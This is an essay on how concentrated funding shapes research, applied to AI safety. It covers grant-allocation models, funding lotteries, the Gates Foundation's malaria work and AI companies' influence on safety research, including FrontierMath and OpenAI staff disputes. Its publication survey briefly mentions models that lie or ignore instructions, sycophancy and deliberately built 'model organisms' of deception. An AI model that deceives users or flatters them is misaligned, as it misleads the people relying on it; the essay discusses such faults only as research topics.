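In a hypothetical field with three research agendas, A, B and C, exactly one is right. The best available estimate gives A a 0.6 chance of being the right one, B 0.3 and C 0.1. The field has enough money for ten equal grants. If the right agenda receives n grants, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)^n, so each extra grant halves the chance of failure. Grants to a wrong agenda achieve nothing.

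Giving all ten grants to A succeeds with probability 0.6 × 1023/1024, or about 0.60. Splitting them five, three and two raises this to 0.6 × 31/32 + 0.3 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 3/4, or about 0.92. The table compares these with other allocations. Its last column replaces the halving rule with a threshold, so the right agenda always succeeds with eight or more grants and never with fewer.

| Who chooses, and how | Chance of success, halving rule | Chance of success, threshold of eight |
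|---|---|---|
| One funder gives all ten grants to A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ten funders all pick A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One funder splits them 5-3-2 | 0.92 | 0 |
| One funder splits them 4-3-3 | 0.91 | 0 |
| One funder ranks the agendas backwards and splits them 2-3-5 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Ten funders choose independently | 0.86 | 0.10 |

Under the halving rule, the tenth grant to A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success, while the first grant to C adds five points. A funder would be right to give A every grant only if it thought A was more than 512 times as likely as either rival.

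The exact proportions hardly matter. A nearly even split does almost as well as 5-3-2, and even a funder that ranks the agendas backwards does much better than one that correctly identifies the favourite and gives it all the money. Critics of a dominant funder should therefore worry less about whether an agenda gets 20 or 30 percent of the money than about whether some plausible agenda gets nothing.

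Ten funders who all pick A do no better than one funder who picks A. In the last row, each funder independently has a 60 percent chance of picking A, 30 percent of picking B and 10 percent of picking C. Their disagreement raises the chance of success to 0.86, so independent judgement matters more than the number of funders. They still do slightly worse than one funder who plans a sensible split, because they sometimes leave an agenda unfunded by chance.

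Ambition can also spread scientists across different methods. Kitcher imagines researchers who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning. Some researchers will therefore leave a crowded method for a less promising one with fewer rivals. With ten such researchers in place of the ten grants, seven would settle on A and three on B, for a 0.86 chance of success. Nobody would choose C, because a lone researcher there has a 5 percent chance of the prize, against 8.5 percent as one of seven on A. A central funder could improve on this by paying someone to work on C. It could also make things worse if salaries kept researchers on A who would otherwise have moved to B to compete for the prize.

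All these figures depend on people being able to recognize success. Kitcher assumes they can in the case of his molecule, but they may not be able to tell whether an alignment method meant for future systems works. If all three agendas produced methods that looked equally good, people would have to adopt A's because it would be the most likely to be right. The 5-3-2 split would then succeed with probability 0.58, which is slightly worse than giving A everything. So a funder that spreads its money across agendas also needs to pay for ways of telling which one has worked.

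### When spreading the money wastes it

If the right agenda needs at least eight grants to succeed, this threshold reverses the advice. A 5-3-2 split is certain to fail, and ten independent funders will rarely give that many grants to the same agenda. A dominant funder that concentrates on A does six times as well as they do. Some research may have such a threshold, for example where a team needs several kinds of specialist and an expensive experiment before it learns anything.

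Most thresholds are less sharp than this. Kitcher also considers methods that improve slowly at first, then quickly once they have a critical mass of workers, and then slowly again. If agendas follow this curve and reach their full promise at eight grants, the 5-3-2 split gives 0.52 and funding only A gives 0.60. The best choice is seven grants to A and three to B, which gives 0.67. This funder is therefore right to drop C, but should still fund B alongside its favourite.

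The case for concentration also weakens as a budget grows. If each agenda needs eight grants, a funder with 16 could fully support both A and B and have a 0.90 chance of success. With 24, it could support all three and be certain of success. Concentration that made sense when AI safety had a few million dollars a year needs a new defence now that one grantmaker expects to commit $1 billion. A funder that says it cannot afford a second agenda should be able to say roughly how much the first one needs, and why.

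### Avin's simulated funder

The ten-grant example starts with a complete list of agendas, but the right one may be something nobody has thought of. Philosophers model this with an epistemic landscape, a map on which each point is a possible research project, similar projects lie close together, and height represents the importance of what a project would discover. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon introduced the idea in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), in which scientists choose where to explore. Shahar Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a central funder that decides who gets to explore, and simulates 50 years of research with grants of two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist adds the project's value to the field's total, tries to move to the best neighbouring point, and competes with newcomers for another grant.

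Avin compares five ways of choosing between candidates:

- Perfect knowledge: the funder picks the most important projects on the whole map. No real funder could do this, so it serves as a benchmark.
- Peer review: the funder picks the most important projects among those close enough to past research for reviewers to judge.
- Lottery: every candidate has the same chance.
- Old boys: the original scientists keep their funding for ever, and nobody new gets in.
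- Triage: half the money goes to the best projects that reviewers can judge, and the other half goes by lottery to projects they cannot judge.

The landscape also changes as scientists explore it. Once a project is finished, repeating it has no value. In the fuller version, a major discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and raises a new hill elsewhere.

On large landscapes (about 10,000 possible projects or more), the lottery and triage find considerably more than peer review. In the fuller version, they do about as well as a funder with perfect knowledge. On small landscapes the choice of method matters less, and in *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, an earlier version of the work, the lottery did slightly worse than methods that used past results. That version also suggests that peer review falls short because it tends to cluster scientists around the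 most promising projects, so one breakthrough makes everybody else's work there less valuable.

The lottery's advantage depends on how far from past work reviewers can judge projects. Avin sets this limit at two steps, citing a study by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues of how reviewers score new ideas. In that study, proposals scored best when about half of their key terms were new to the literature, and scores fell sharply when more than 70 percent were. If reviewers can judge projects four or five steps away, triage still beats peer review, but the case for a pure lottery is weaker.

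Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealized model. In this one, all scientists are equally able, every project succeeds, and nobody shares findings before a grant ends. The simulated funder also waits for proposals, whereas Coefficient Giving increasingly comes up with a project and then looks for a founder. Most of the comparisons average only five runs per method.

Two other omissions matter particularly for AI safety. No point on the map lies below zero, so a random grant can waste money but cannot make the world more dangerous. The simulated field also has 50 years to benefit from exploring, whereas a funder that expects dangerous systems within five years has more reason to use what it already knows. But AI safety reviewers have few past successes to judge by, so they may be more short-sighted than Avin's.

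### Equal shares instead of a draw

A lottery gives a lot of money to a few people and nothing to the rest. Baseline funding gives every researcher a small, steady amount without a competition, as universities can do with block grants. It also supports ideas that reviewers would reject. Avin did not include baseline funding, but Sakamoto (2023) built a more general simulation to compare it with a lottery in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*

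Twenty scientists share a fixed budget in each round. Part of it goes to the five who found the most in the previous round. The rest goes either to five scientists chosen by lottery or to all twenty equally. Scientists who do no research for two rounds in a row leave the field, and newcomers replace them. Some newcomers come from other disciplines with ideas that may be completely new, and the others start where an existing laboratory is working.

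Equal shares do clearly better than a lottery when fewer than about a fifth of newcomers come from other disciplines. Under a lottery, a scientist working alone on an odd idea soon has a run of bad luck and leaves, and the replacement usually comes from an established laboratory. Equal shares give that scientist a small income, enough to keep going until they find something. When more newcomers come from outside, the field gets new ideas anyway, and the lottery does better, but only slightly.

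Some competition still helps because it moves money towards discoveries once they are made. In a field closed to outsiders, Sakamoto gets the best long-run results when 20 to 40 percent of the money is awarded competitively and the rest is shared equally. Over a shorter period, the best competitive share is 60 to 80 percent, which again matters to anyone who thinks time is short.

Many people who come to AI safety from other disciplines enter through programmes where they learn their mentors' methods. They may therefore explore no more widely than the newcomers from Sakamoto's laboratories, which is a reason to favour baseline funding.

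The main weakness of the argument is that Sakamoto assumes research output is proportional to money, so that a tenth of a grant buys a tenth of the research. He acknowledges that a very small grant may not support any research. If the right agenda needed eight of the ten grants in the earlier example, equal shares would be as useless as the 5-3-2 split.

### The Gates Foundation and malaria

Arata Kochi, who ran the malaria programme of the World Health Organization (WHO), thought a well-meaning funder was harming his field. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) reports on his memo to the head of the WHO, which described the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation's money as crucial but warned of "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences". Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with linked funding that gave each an interest in protecting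 the others' work, and that independent reviewers were becoming hard to find. He also complained that the foundation answered only to itself and pushed to turn its own research into policy.

The foundation had become dominant. It had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, or roughly $150 million a year. In the late 1990s, all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year. *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) found that the money was also concentrated among recipients, with 20 organisations sharing 65 percent of the $8.95 billion the foundation had awarded for global health over ten years.

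Tadataka Yamada, who directed global health work at the foundation, replied that it did not second-guess scientists or hold them captive, and that it encouraged plenty of outside review. A WHO spokeswoman said the memo was one department's view, and that the committees that set WHO policy included scientists without Gates money. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, called the memo "dead right" and said that Gates-financed policy groups suffered from groupthink.

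Kochi's main example was a treatment called IPTi, in which infants get a dose of an old malaria drug at their routine vaccinations. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) reports that a 2001 trial in Tanzania found that it reduced malaria cases by 59 percent. Two years later, researchers formed a consortium with Gates money to test the treatment elsewhere and turn it into policy. They expected to have enough evidence for a recommendation by the end of 2005.

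Later trials found a smaller effect, with a pooled reduction of 30 percent. A WHO expert group supported the treatment in October 2006 but changed its mind a year later, after two trials in Ghana had reported severe reactions to the drug. Meanwhile, the foundation had asked the Institute of Medicine for an outside review. *Assessment of the Role of Intermittent Preventive Treatment for Malaria in Infants* concluded in July 2008 that the treatment was worth further investment. Some of D'Souza and Parkhurst's interviewees thought commissioning the review had undermined the WHO. The WHO's experts finally endorsed the treatment in April 2009.

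So Kochi was right that the foundation put pressure on the WHO, but it is much less clear that the foundation's money distorted the evidence. Oliveira Cruz and Walt's *Brokering the boundary between science and advocacy* lists who paid for each trial. The German government was the main funder of the two Ghanaian trials that made the experts hesitate. But the consortium also paid for a trial in Tanzania that found no protection from the same drug, and the researchers published that result. The WHO could wait for better evidence because its authority and some of the evidence came from outside the foundation.

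The delay may have done harm. In 2021 GiveWell concluded that the evidence for the treatment was strong, and considered it promising enough for a small grant to learn more. Governments have been less enthusiastic. *Perception of Malaria Chemoprevention Interventions in Infants and Children in Eight Sub-Saharan African Countries* describes Sierra Leone as the only country that gives the treatment routinely. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana and Senegal ran pilots and then decided against it, partly because nobody had involved their policymakers from the start and partly because the results did not convince them.

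A similar treatment for older children suggests that the foundation's size was not the whole problem. The foundation funded that research too, but the WHO recommended the treatment in 2012 with little conflict, and people involved described the process as a model. The trials had consistent results, with a pooled reduction in malaria of 75 percent. The researchers also asked national officials early on what they needed to know, and never formed an official consortium to campaign for a policy. By 2012, partly because of the quarrel over infants, the WHO had created a new malaria advisory committee to make its recommendations more independent and transparent.

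Both case studies are about how evidence becomes policy, so they don't settle Kochi's broader charge that the foundation was narrowing what malaria scientists studied. The foundation clearly influenced their priorities. In 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. According to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*, the foundation then put a lot of emphasis on a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease but would not protect the person who received it. Such a vaccine makes sense if the goal is eradication, but much less sense if the goal is to protect as many people as possible in the next ten years. Kochi thought that talk of eradication was counterproductive.

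But most of this money was new. Drug companies had largely abandoned malaria before the foundation arrived, and the foundation's favoured projects could take up a growing share of the field's funding without leaving less money for other projects. To show that the field had narrowed, a critic would need to find questions that malaria scientists stopped studying because of the foundation, but Kochi's evidence was mainly about reviewers and policy.

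### Lotteries, baseline grants and delegated budgets

A lottery is the most direct way to protect a field from one funder's mistakes, since a funder that does not choose cannot reject an idea on a hunch. Luck already plays a large part in funding decisions, which weakens the usual objection that a lottery would replace expert judgement with luck. Sakamoto cites a study in which Nicholas Graves and colleagues repeatedly resampled the scores that Australian reviewers had given to medical proposals. Only 255 of the 620 proposals that had won funding won it in every resampling.

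Several funders now award some grants partly by lottery. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots to break ties, and agencies in New Zealand, Austria, Canada and Britain have tried other versions. Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, calls these "decaf lotteries". Researchers still have to write proposals, and the experts who screen them may reject the unorthodox ideas that a lottery is supposed to protect. He would abolish proposals, give most of the money to universities as block grants, and distribute the rest by a pure lottery.

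A pure lottery would be a bad way to fund AI safety, because a funder must be able to reject projects that could make AI more dangerous. Roumbanis is right that any screening lets some of the funder's prejudices back in. A funder could limit this by screening only for basic competence and danger, and by asking someone who does not share its views to check the rejections. I would not expect this to save much time, but the funder could compare the projects it drew at random with the ones it chose, and so learn whether its judgement was better than chance.

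Baseline grants protect better against self-censorship, because a researcher with a guaranteed salary for five years can publish an unwelcome result without worrying about next year's application. Such grants suit mathematical and conceptual work, where salaries are the main cost. They are less useful for experiments on large models, since an equal share of the money might not pay for a single one. Someone also has to decide who counts as an AI safety researcher, and if the dominant funder makes that decision, it can still exclude the people it finds least convincing.

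Delegated grantmaking is more promising where research is expensive. The funder gives several people their own budgets and lets them make grants without its approval. Kitcher describes how, when a scientific method needs a critical mass of workers, one person who switches to it achieves nothing, but a laboratory director who brings a whole team may succeed. He concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible. A delegate with enough money could similarly fund a critical mass of researchers to work on an agenda that the main funder doubts.

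Delegates help only if they disagree with the funder and with one another. If a foundation picks ten admirers of agenda A, the result is the same as having ten funders who all pick A. A foundation should choose some delegates because they think its strategy is mistaken, and let them keep their budgets for several years even if it dislikes their grants. Hiring more grantmakers is a weaker remedy if they still need a colleague's approval to fund something the foundation thinks is wrong.

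A dominant funder that funds both cheap and expensive research agendas could reasonably use both baseline grants and delegates, and keep a small lottery for proposals its staff cannot judge. But it could also cancel all three. Malaria researchers had a protection that no funder can provide alone, because the German government could pay for trials in Ghana whether or not the Gates Foundation liked the results.

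## AI companies as funders and employers of safety researchers

An AI company decides who may test its unreleased models, see how people use its products or learn how it trained its models. It often also pays the people who study these things. AI safety researchers who find a new funder therefore often still need the company's permission to do their work, whereas malaria researchers who do so can run a trial without the old funder's permission.

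A company can influence safety research by employing researchers, by giving grants and by controlling access to things that researchers need. Employers may tell their staff what to work on, and there is nothing wrong with a company having its safety team study its own models. Its grants to outsiders raise the same issues as a foundation's grants, but the company also has a financial stake in the results. Control of access has the widest reach because it affects even researchers who have never taken the company's money.

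### Employees

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by Joseph Bak-Coleman, Cailin O'Connor, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, reports that scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Their employers also supply their computing power and models, so these scientists seem highly dependent on them.

The best researchers at AI companies are hard to replace, which gives them bargaining power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt that was reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) described a dispute at OpenAI from internal messages. A university researcher on a company grant has no comparable power over the company.

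Bargaining power protects a researcher's job better than their line of research. Someone who leaves one AI company may find work at another within weeks, but can't take the data along. If the old employer did not want a question answered, and it can be answered only with that employer's data, changing jobs doesn't help the researcher answer it.

### Grants, and the comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), first circulated in 2020, tried to count how many academics take money from technology companies. It covered computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58 percent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. Including student funding and past employment, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie.

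Among all professors who worked on AI and whose funding was known, the share who had received company money was also 58 percent (48 of 83). Companies were paying for a great deal of AI research, but the count is no evidence that they singled out people who studied ethics or chose them for their views.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) traces company money through the acknowledgements in papers and finds that company-funded papers attract more citations and are more insular. The extra citations may only mean that companies fund researchers who were already prominent, but they still matter for industrial selection because newcomers tend to learn from the people whose work they see most. Acknowledgements probably miss a lot of funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used Meta's research blog to identify more than a thousand people the company had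 funded, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its money. This is only a rough check because it compares people with papers.

The name "Grey Hoodie" alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris recruited scientists to oppose rules on secondhand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies fund academics for some of the same reasons tobacco companies did: to look responsible, influence universities, shape research questions and find useful allies. The tobacco industry's research council refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, and the industry funded research on whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. The nearest parallel Abdalla and Abdalla offer is a leaked instruction for Google scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research.

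Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge weaknesses in their comparison of technology companies to tobacco companies. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to hand over documents that revealed their motives. No such documents exist for the technology companies, so they don't claim to have proved intent. They also accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much harder to trace a social harm to an algorithm than a death to smoking. They chose tobacco partly to provoke a negative gut reaction in readers, after colleagues had dismissed the problem. Such a reaction may help persuade readers, but it isn't evidence about AI.

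The comparison also fails in a way that matters more for safety research, because an AI company has reason to want accurate research on some of its product's faults. A tobacco company had little use for proof that its product killed people, because it could not fix the product. An AI company has commercial reasons to find out why its model lies or ignores instructions, and may be able to fix the problem. It has less reason to want research on profitable features that harm people.

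Tobacco researchers also had the advantage of being able to buy cigarettes, whereas outsiders who study AI can buy access to a finished product but usually not to the systems behind it.

### Models that outsiders borrow

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) measured how much language technology researchers rely on companies. In a sample of 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on large amounts of text. Companies had made nearly all of these models. Industry accounted for 13 percent of papers in the field in 2022, but its share of the datasets, models and earlier results that the sampled papers relied on was at least three times as high.

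That benchmark exaggerates the reliance, because 44 of the 100 papers in the sample had an author from industry, which makes a high rate of industry citations less surprising than it would be in a purely academic sample. Aitken and colleagues say that their results do not prove capture, and that it is very hard to distinguish capture from useful collaboration without evidence of intent or of what would have happened otherwise.

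A researcher's dependence on a company also varies with how the company shares its model. If researchers can download the model, they can keep using their copies even when the company dislikes their results. If the company sells access through an online service, it can change the model in the middle of a study or close a researcher's account.

### Which mechanisms have a record in AI?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain how a company can distort what scientists learn about its products without committing fraud. Most of their evidence concerns social media. The table lists it alongside the evidence for AI, including the disputes at OpenAI discussed below.

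| Mechanism | Evidence from social media | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Burying internal research | Leaked Meta documents on harm to children and teenagers | Complaints from former staff, but no comparable leak |
| Publishing selectively | Published successes against hate speech, no known published failures | Allegations about OpenAI's economic research |
| Biased study design | Meta's choice of tests and conditions in several studies | A risk, with no well-documented case |
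| Funding selectively | Platforms' support for studies of user behaviour | Widespread grants, but little evidence of how companies choose |
| Restricting access | Closed data feeds, lawsuits, incomplete data | Companies keep records of real-world use to themselves |

The strongest evidence that companies bury research comes from Meta. Four staff members gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had suppressed research on risks to children, including those using its virtual reality headsets. They said that Meta had deleted evidence and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

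As an example from AI, Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru. They say Google fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models, while Google has maintained that she resigned. Under either account, the public could eventually read the paper, so the case is evidence of pressure on a researcher, not of a hidden finding.

Selective publishing is harder to prove because outsiders don't know which results a company hasn't published. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. But hate speech had risen during the protests of 2020 and was falling on every platform, so some of the decline would have happened without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, and think it unlikely that the company succeeded on its first attempt.

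Their examples of design bias vary in strength. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in ten. A later collaboration with academics found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of effects tested raised the p-value to 0.076, so the researchers did not count the result as significant, although it would have met the earlier study's threshold. The difference looks bad for Meta, but the first study dates from 2010 and the second from 2024, and many scientists became stricter about statistics in between.

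In the other, more serious example, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while academics were studying Facebook's effect on the 2020 election. The measures reduced the amount of harmful content that users saw, but reviewers and editors did not know about them when they assessed the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to filtering a factory's smoke only while somebody measures the pollution. An AI company could similarly give researchers a version of a model with stronger safeguards than the one its customers use, though nobody has documented such a case.

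Restricted access is the most clearly documented mechanism in AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists information that companies hold and outsiders mostly cannot see: conversations with users, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. Companies can have good reasons to keep this information private, since it contains personal details and trade secrets, but it could also help someone sue them.

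### What companies publish and leave out

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 report by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes papers on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause a large-scale accident or enable large-scale misuse. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, which companies use to train models to give answers people approve of. Another 19 were about interpretability, 10 about making models reliable in unusual situations and 9 about testing for dangerous abilities. The other seven categories had 11 papers between them, with none on control or on the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another.

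The three also asked how each kind of research would benefit a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, for example, but it also made chatbots more helpful, so companies have a strong commercial reason to pay for it.

They named three topics that companies had hardly published on and would probably gain little from in future:

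- interactions between AI systems;
- systems that are safe by design, for example because of a mathematical proof about their behaviour;
- "model organisms", which are deliberately created examples of deception or other bad behaviour that researchers use to test safety methods.

Control was not on this list although it also had no papers, which implies that they expected companies to become more interested in it. Expected company interest is a more useful guide for other funders than the number of papers, because a topic that companies are about to take up needs less outside money than one they will keep ignoring.

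The 2024 count predates most of the current models, and it leaves out unpublished research. A company may keep a method secret so that criminals can't work around it or competitors can't benefit from it. Its staff may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper.

To look for gaps in research, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. Companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias largely to academics.

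Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords on eight risky uses and effects of released products. They report that only 4 percent of company papers dealt with these subjects, which they call severe neglect, compared with 6 percent of university papers. The rates in the table are calculated from their counts, which they adjusted for papers with authors from several institutions.

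| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published on factual and coding errors at twice the rate of universities, but on misinformation at only about a third of the universities' rate. This roughly fits the incentives analysis. Customers notice when a chatbot gets a fact wrong or writes code that doesn't run, and may stop paying for it, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. But most of the company figures are based on fewer than ten papers, so a few more papers could change the comparison.

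The rates are probably also too low for both groups. The search for medical papers looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance" in titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. The search on persuasion and addiction would miss a paper that mentioned only manipulation.

Company money does not seem to be the main reason for the neglect of addictive design, since universities have hardly studied it either. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from companies or universities on addiction to AI or the relationships that people form with it. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that addiction and the loss of skills are overlooked risks, finds a similar pattern in the wider field. The leading AI venues it examined published more than 2,000 AI safety papers in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022, but leaks of sensitive information and hateful or discriminatory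 output remained the main topics.

Cost may be one reason some researchers don't study users. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers in every discipline valued studies of human subjects more than they practised them, and they named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One had to abandon a study of how people work with AI because it would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. An academic with no tie to industry could therefore have good career reasons to avoid studying users.

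Strauss and colleagues suggest that a philosophy concerned with threats to human survival also contributed to the skew by shaping research at companies and some university centres. If they are right, part of the skew comes from sincere priorities and would remain without the profit motive. Universities are also an imperfect comparison, since many of their AI researchers have taken company money.

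These counts support a modest charge of agenda bias against companies, since their published research leans towards methods that improve the product and faults that customers notice. The charge of capture is stronger on questions about released products that researchers can answer only with the companies' records. A foundation's grant will not give an independent researcher the records needed to find out how often a chatbot encourages delusions, whether the problem grows over months of use and whether a design change made it worse. However strong the public evidence of harm, companies can leave such questions unanswered, and outsiders have no way to correct the companies.

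### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to measure AI models' ability. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent (Fortune, 2025). The public learned afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch would hold back. Epoch's project lead said in January 2025 that this set was still in development, so Epoch could not yet confirm OpenAI's score for itself.

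Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI was paying for it. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* brought the complaint to wide attention. In the discussion under it, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said the contract had barred the group from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

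There is no good evidence that the result was false. OpenAI denied training on the problems or using them to guide the development of o3. But a high score is weaker evidence when the company whose model is being tested has the answers. Readers in December 2024 couldn't take this into account because they didn't know about the arrangement.

The contract also wronged the mathematicians, even if the score was accurate. Some might have refused to help an AI company measure its progress, and the secrecy denied them that choice.

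Epoch AI depended on OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath. It had approached several potential funders, and problems of this quality are expensive to produce. But the episode falls short of capture, because a contributor complained in public and Epoch changed its policy. Epoch later acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its FrontierMath results. For future benchmarks, it promised to keep ownership, offer every AI company access on fair terms and disclose its funding early. It could make these promises partly because it has other donors.

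### Complaints from OpenAI's researchers

In September 2025 Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team. In a farewell message he wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on WIRED's reporting, describes accusations that OpenAI held back work on the economic harm AI might do, and reports that at least one other team member had left.

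Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as describe problems. This is a reasonable view of a company's purpose, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI withheld sound findings because they were unwelcome. A list of the studies the team abandoned, with the reason for each, would be much better evidence than either side's statement.

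OpenAI had faced similar complaints before. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for very advanced AI, had faced problems before he left over what he could publish. It also recalled that chief executive Sam Altman had criticized Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company. Several complaints from different parts of OpenAI are harder to dismiss than one. Still, people who leave unhappy are more likely to speak out than those who published without trouble.

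In October 2026, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI published an open letter. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said they had lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to Jamaica Observer's *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* (2026). OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust". The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*.

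Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and the rule may have been too strict for people whose work required them to talk to outsiders. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers also warned of a chilling effect on other employees. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid anything that looks similar, including work the company would have allowed.

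### The companies' case

Companies have a strong reason to do safety research themselves. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Some faults may appear only in the most capable models. If companies left all the research to independent academics, they would often study the wrong systems.

Some of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed readily admitted that AI companies also have records of real use and many of the best researchers. One wanted companies to make their riskier research more academic. Another, a manager at a nonprofit, objected that people trust a company's findings because its scientists are so good, even though the company has a business reason to make its models look robust. Both are right. Skilled researchers make a study more likely to be competent, but they don't choose which of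 their studies the public sees.

The companies' best answer to the charge of suppression is that they sometimes publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic has reported that people used its model Claude to commit recruitment fraud, develop malware and run fake accounts to influence politics. It has also published research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The research on sycophancy is better evidence of openness than a report on criminal misuse. A misuse report embarrasses the company, but much of the blame falls on users, and Strauss and colleagues complain that company disclosures focus on malicious use while ignoring harm from ordinary commercial use. Sycophancy is a fault in the product, and one that may please customers, so a company that publishes on it has given its researchers some freedom to report bad news. Outsiders still can't tell how much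 other bad news the company has withheld.

### Guaranteed publication and pooled money

A contract that guarantees publication would help most with selective publishing. A company could give up any right to approve outside grantees' papers and keep only a short period to point out private data or dangerous details. Someone independent should decide what to remove, since a company could call any unwelcome result dangerous. The contract should also let researchers name their funder from the start, which Epoch's did not.

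Some journals offer a stronger guarantee, called a registered report. They review a study's design before the researchers collect the data, and promise to publish whatever the results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company already holding the data can run the analysis privately, and invite academics to register the study only if it likes the result. The guarantee then makes a selected result look more trustworthy than it is.

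To prevent this, the guarantee would have to apply before the company first sees the results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that the law might require companies to disclose which experiments they run, even if the results stay private. An AI company could list its safety studies in a register without revealing how to misuse a model. Outsiders would then know how many studies were never published. However, a company might respond by running fewer safety studies.

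Pooled funds address a different problem, the company's power to choose whom it pays. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies air pollution with roughly equal funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle makers, neither of which selects the studies. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two major studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. Industry had disputed the studies, but the reanalysis, which car makers had helped pay for, broadly confirmed them and so supported stricter rules.

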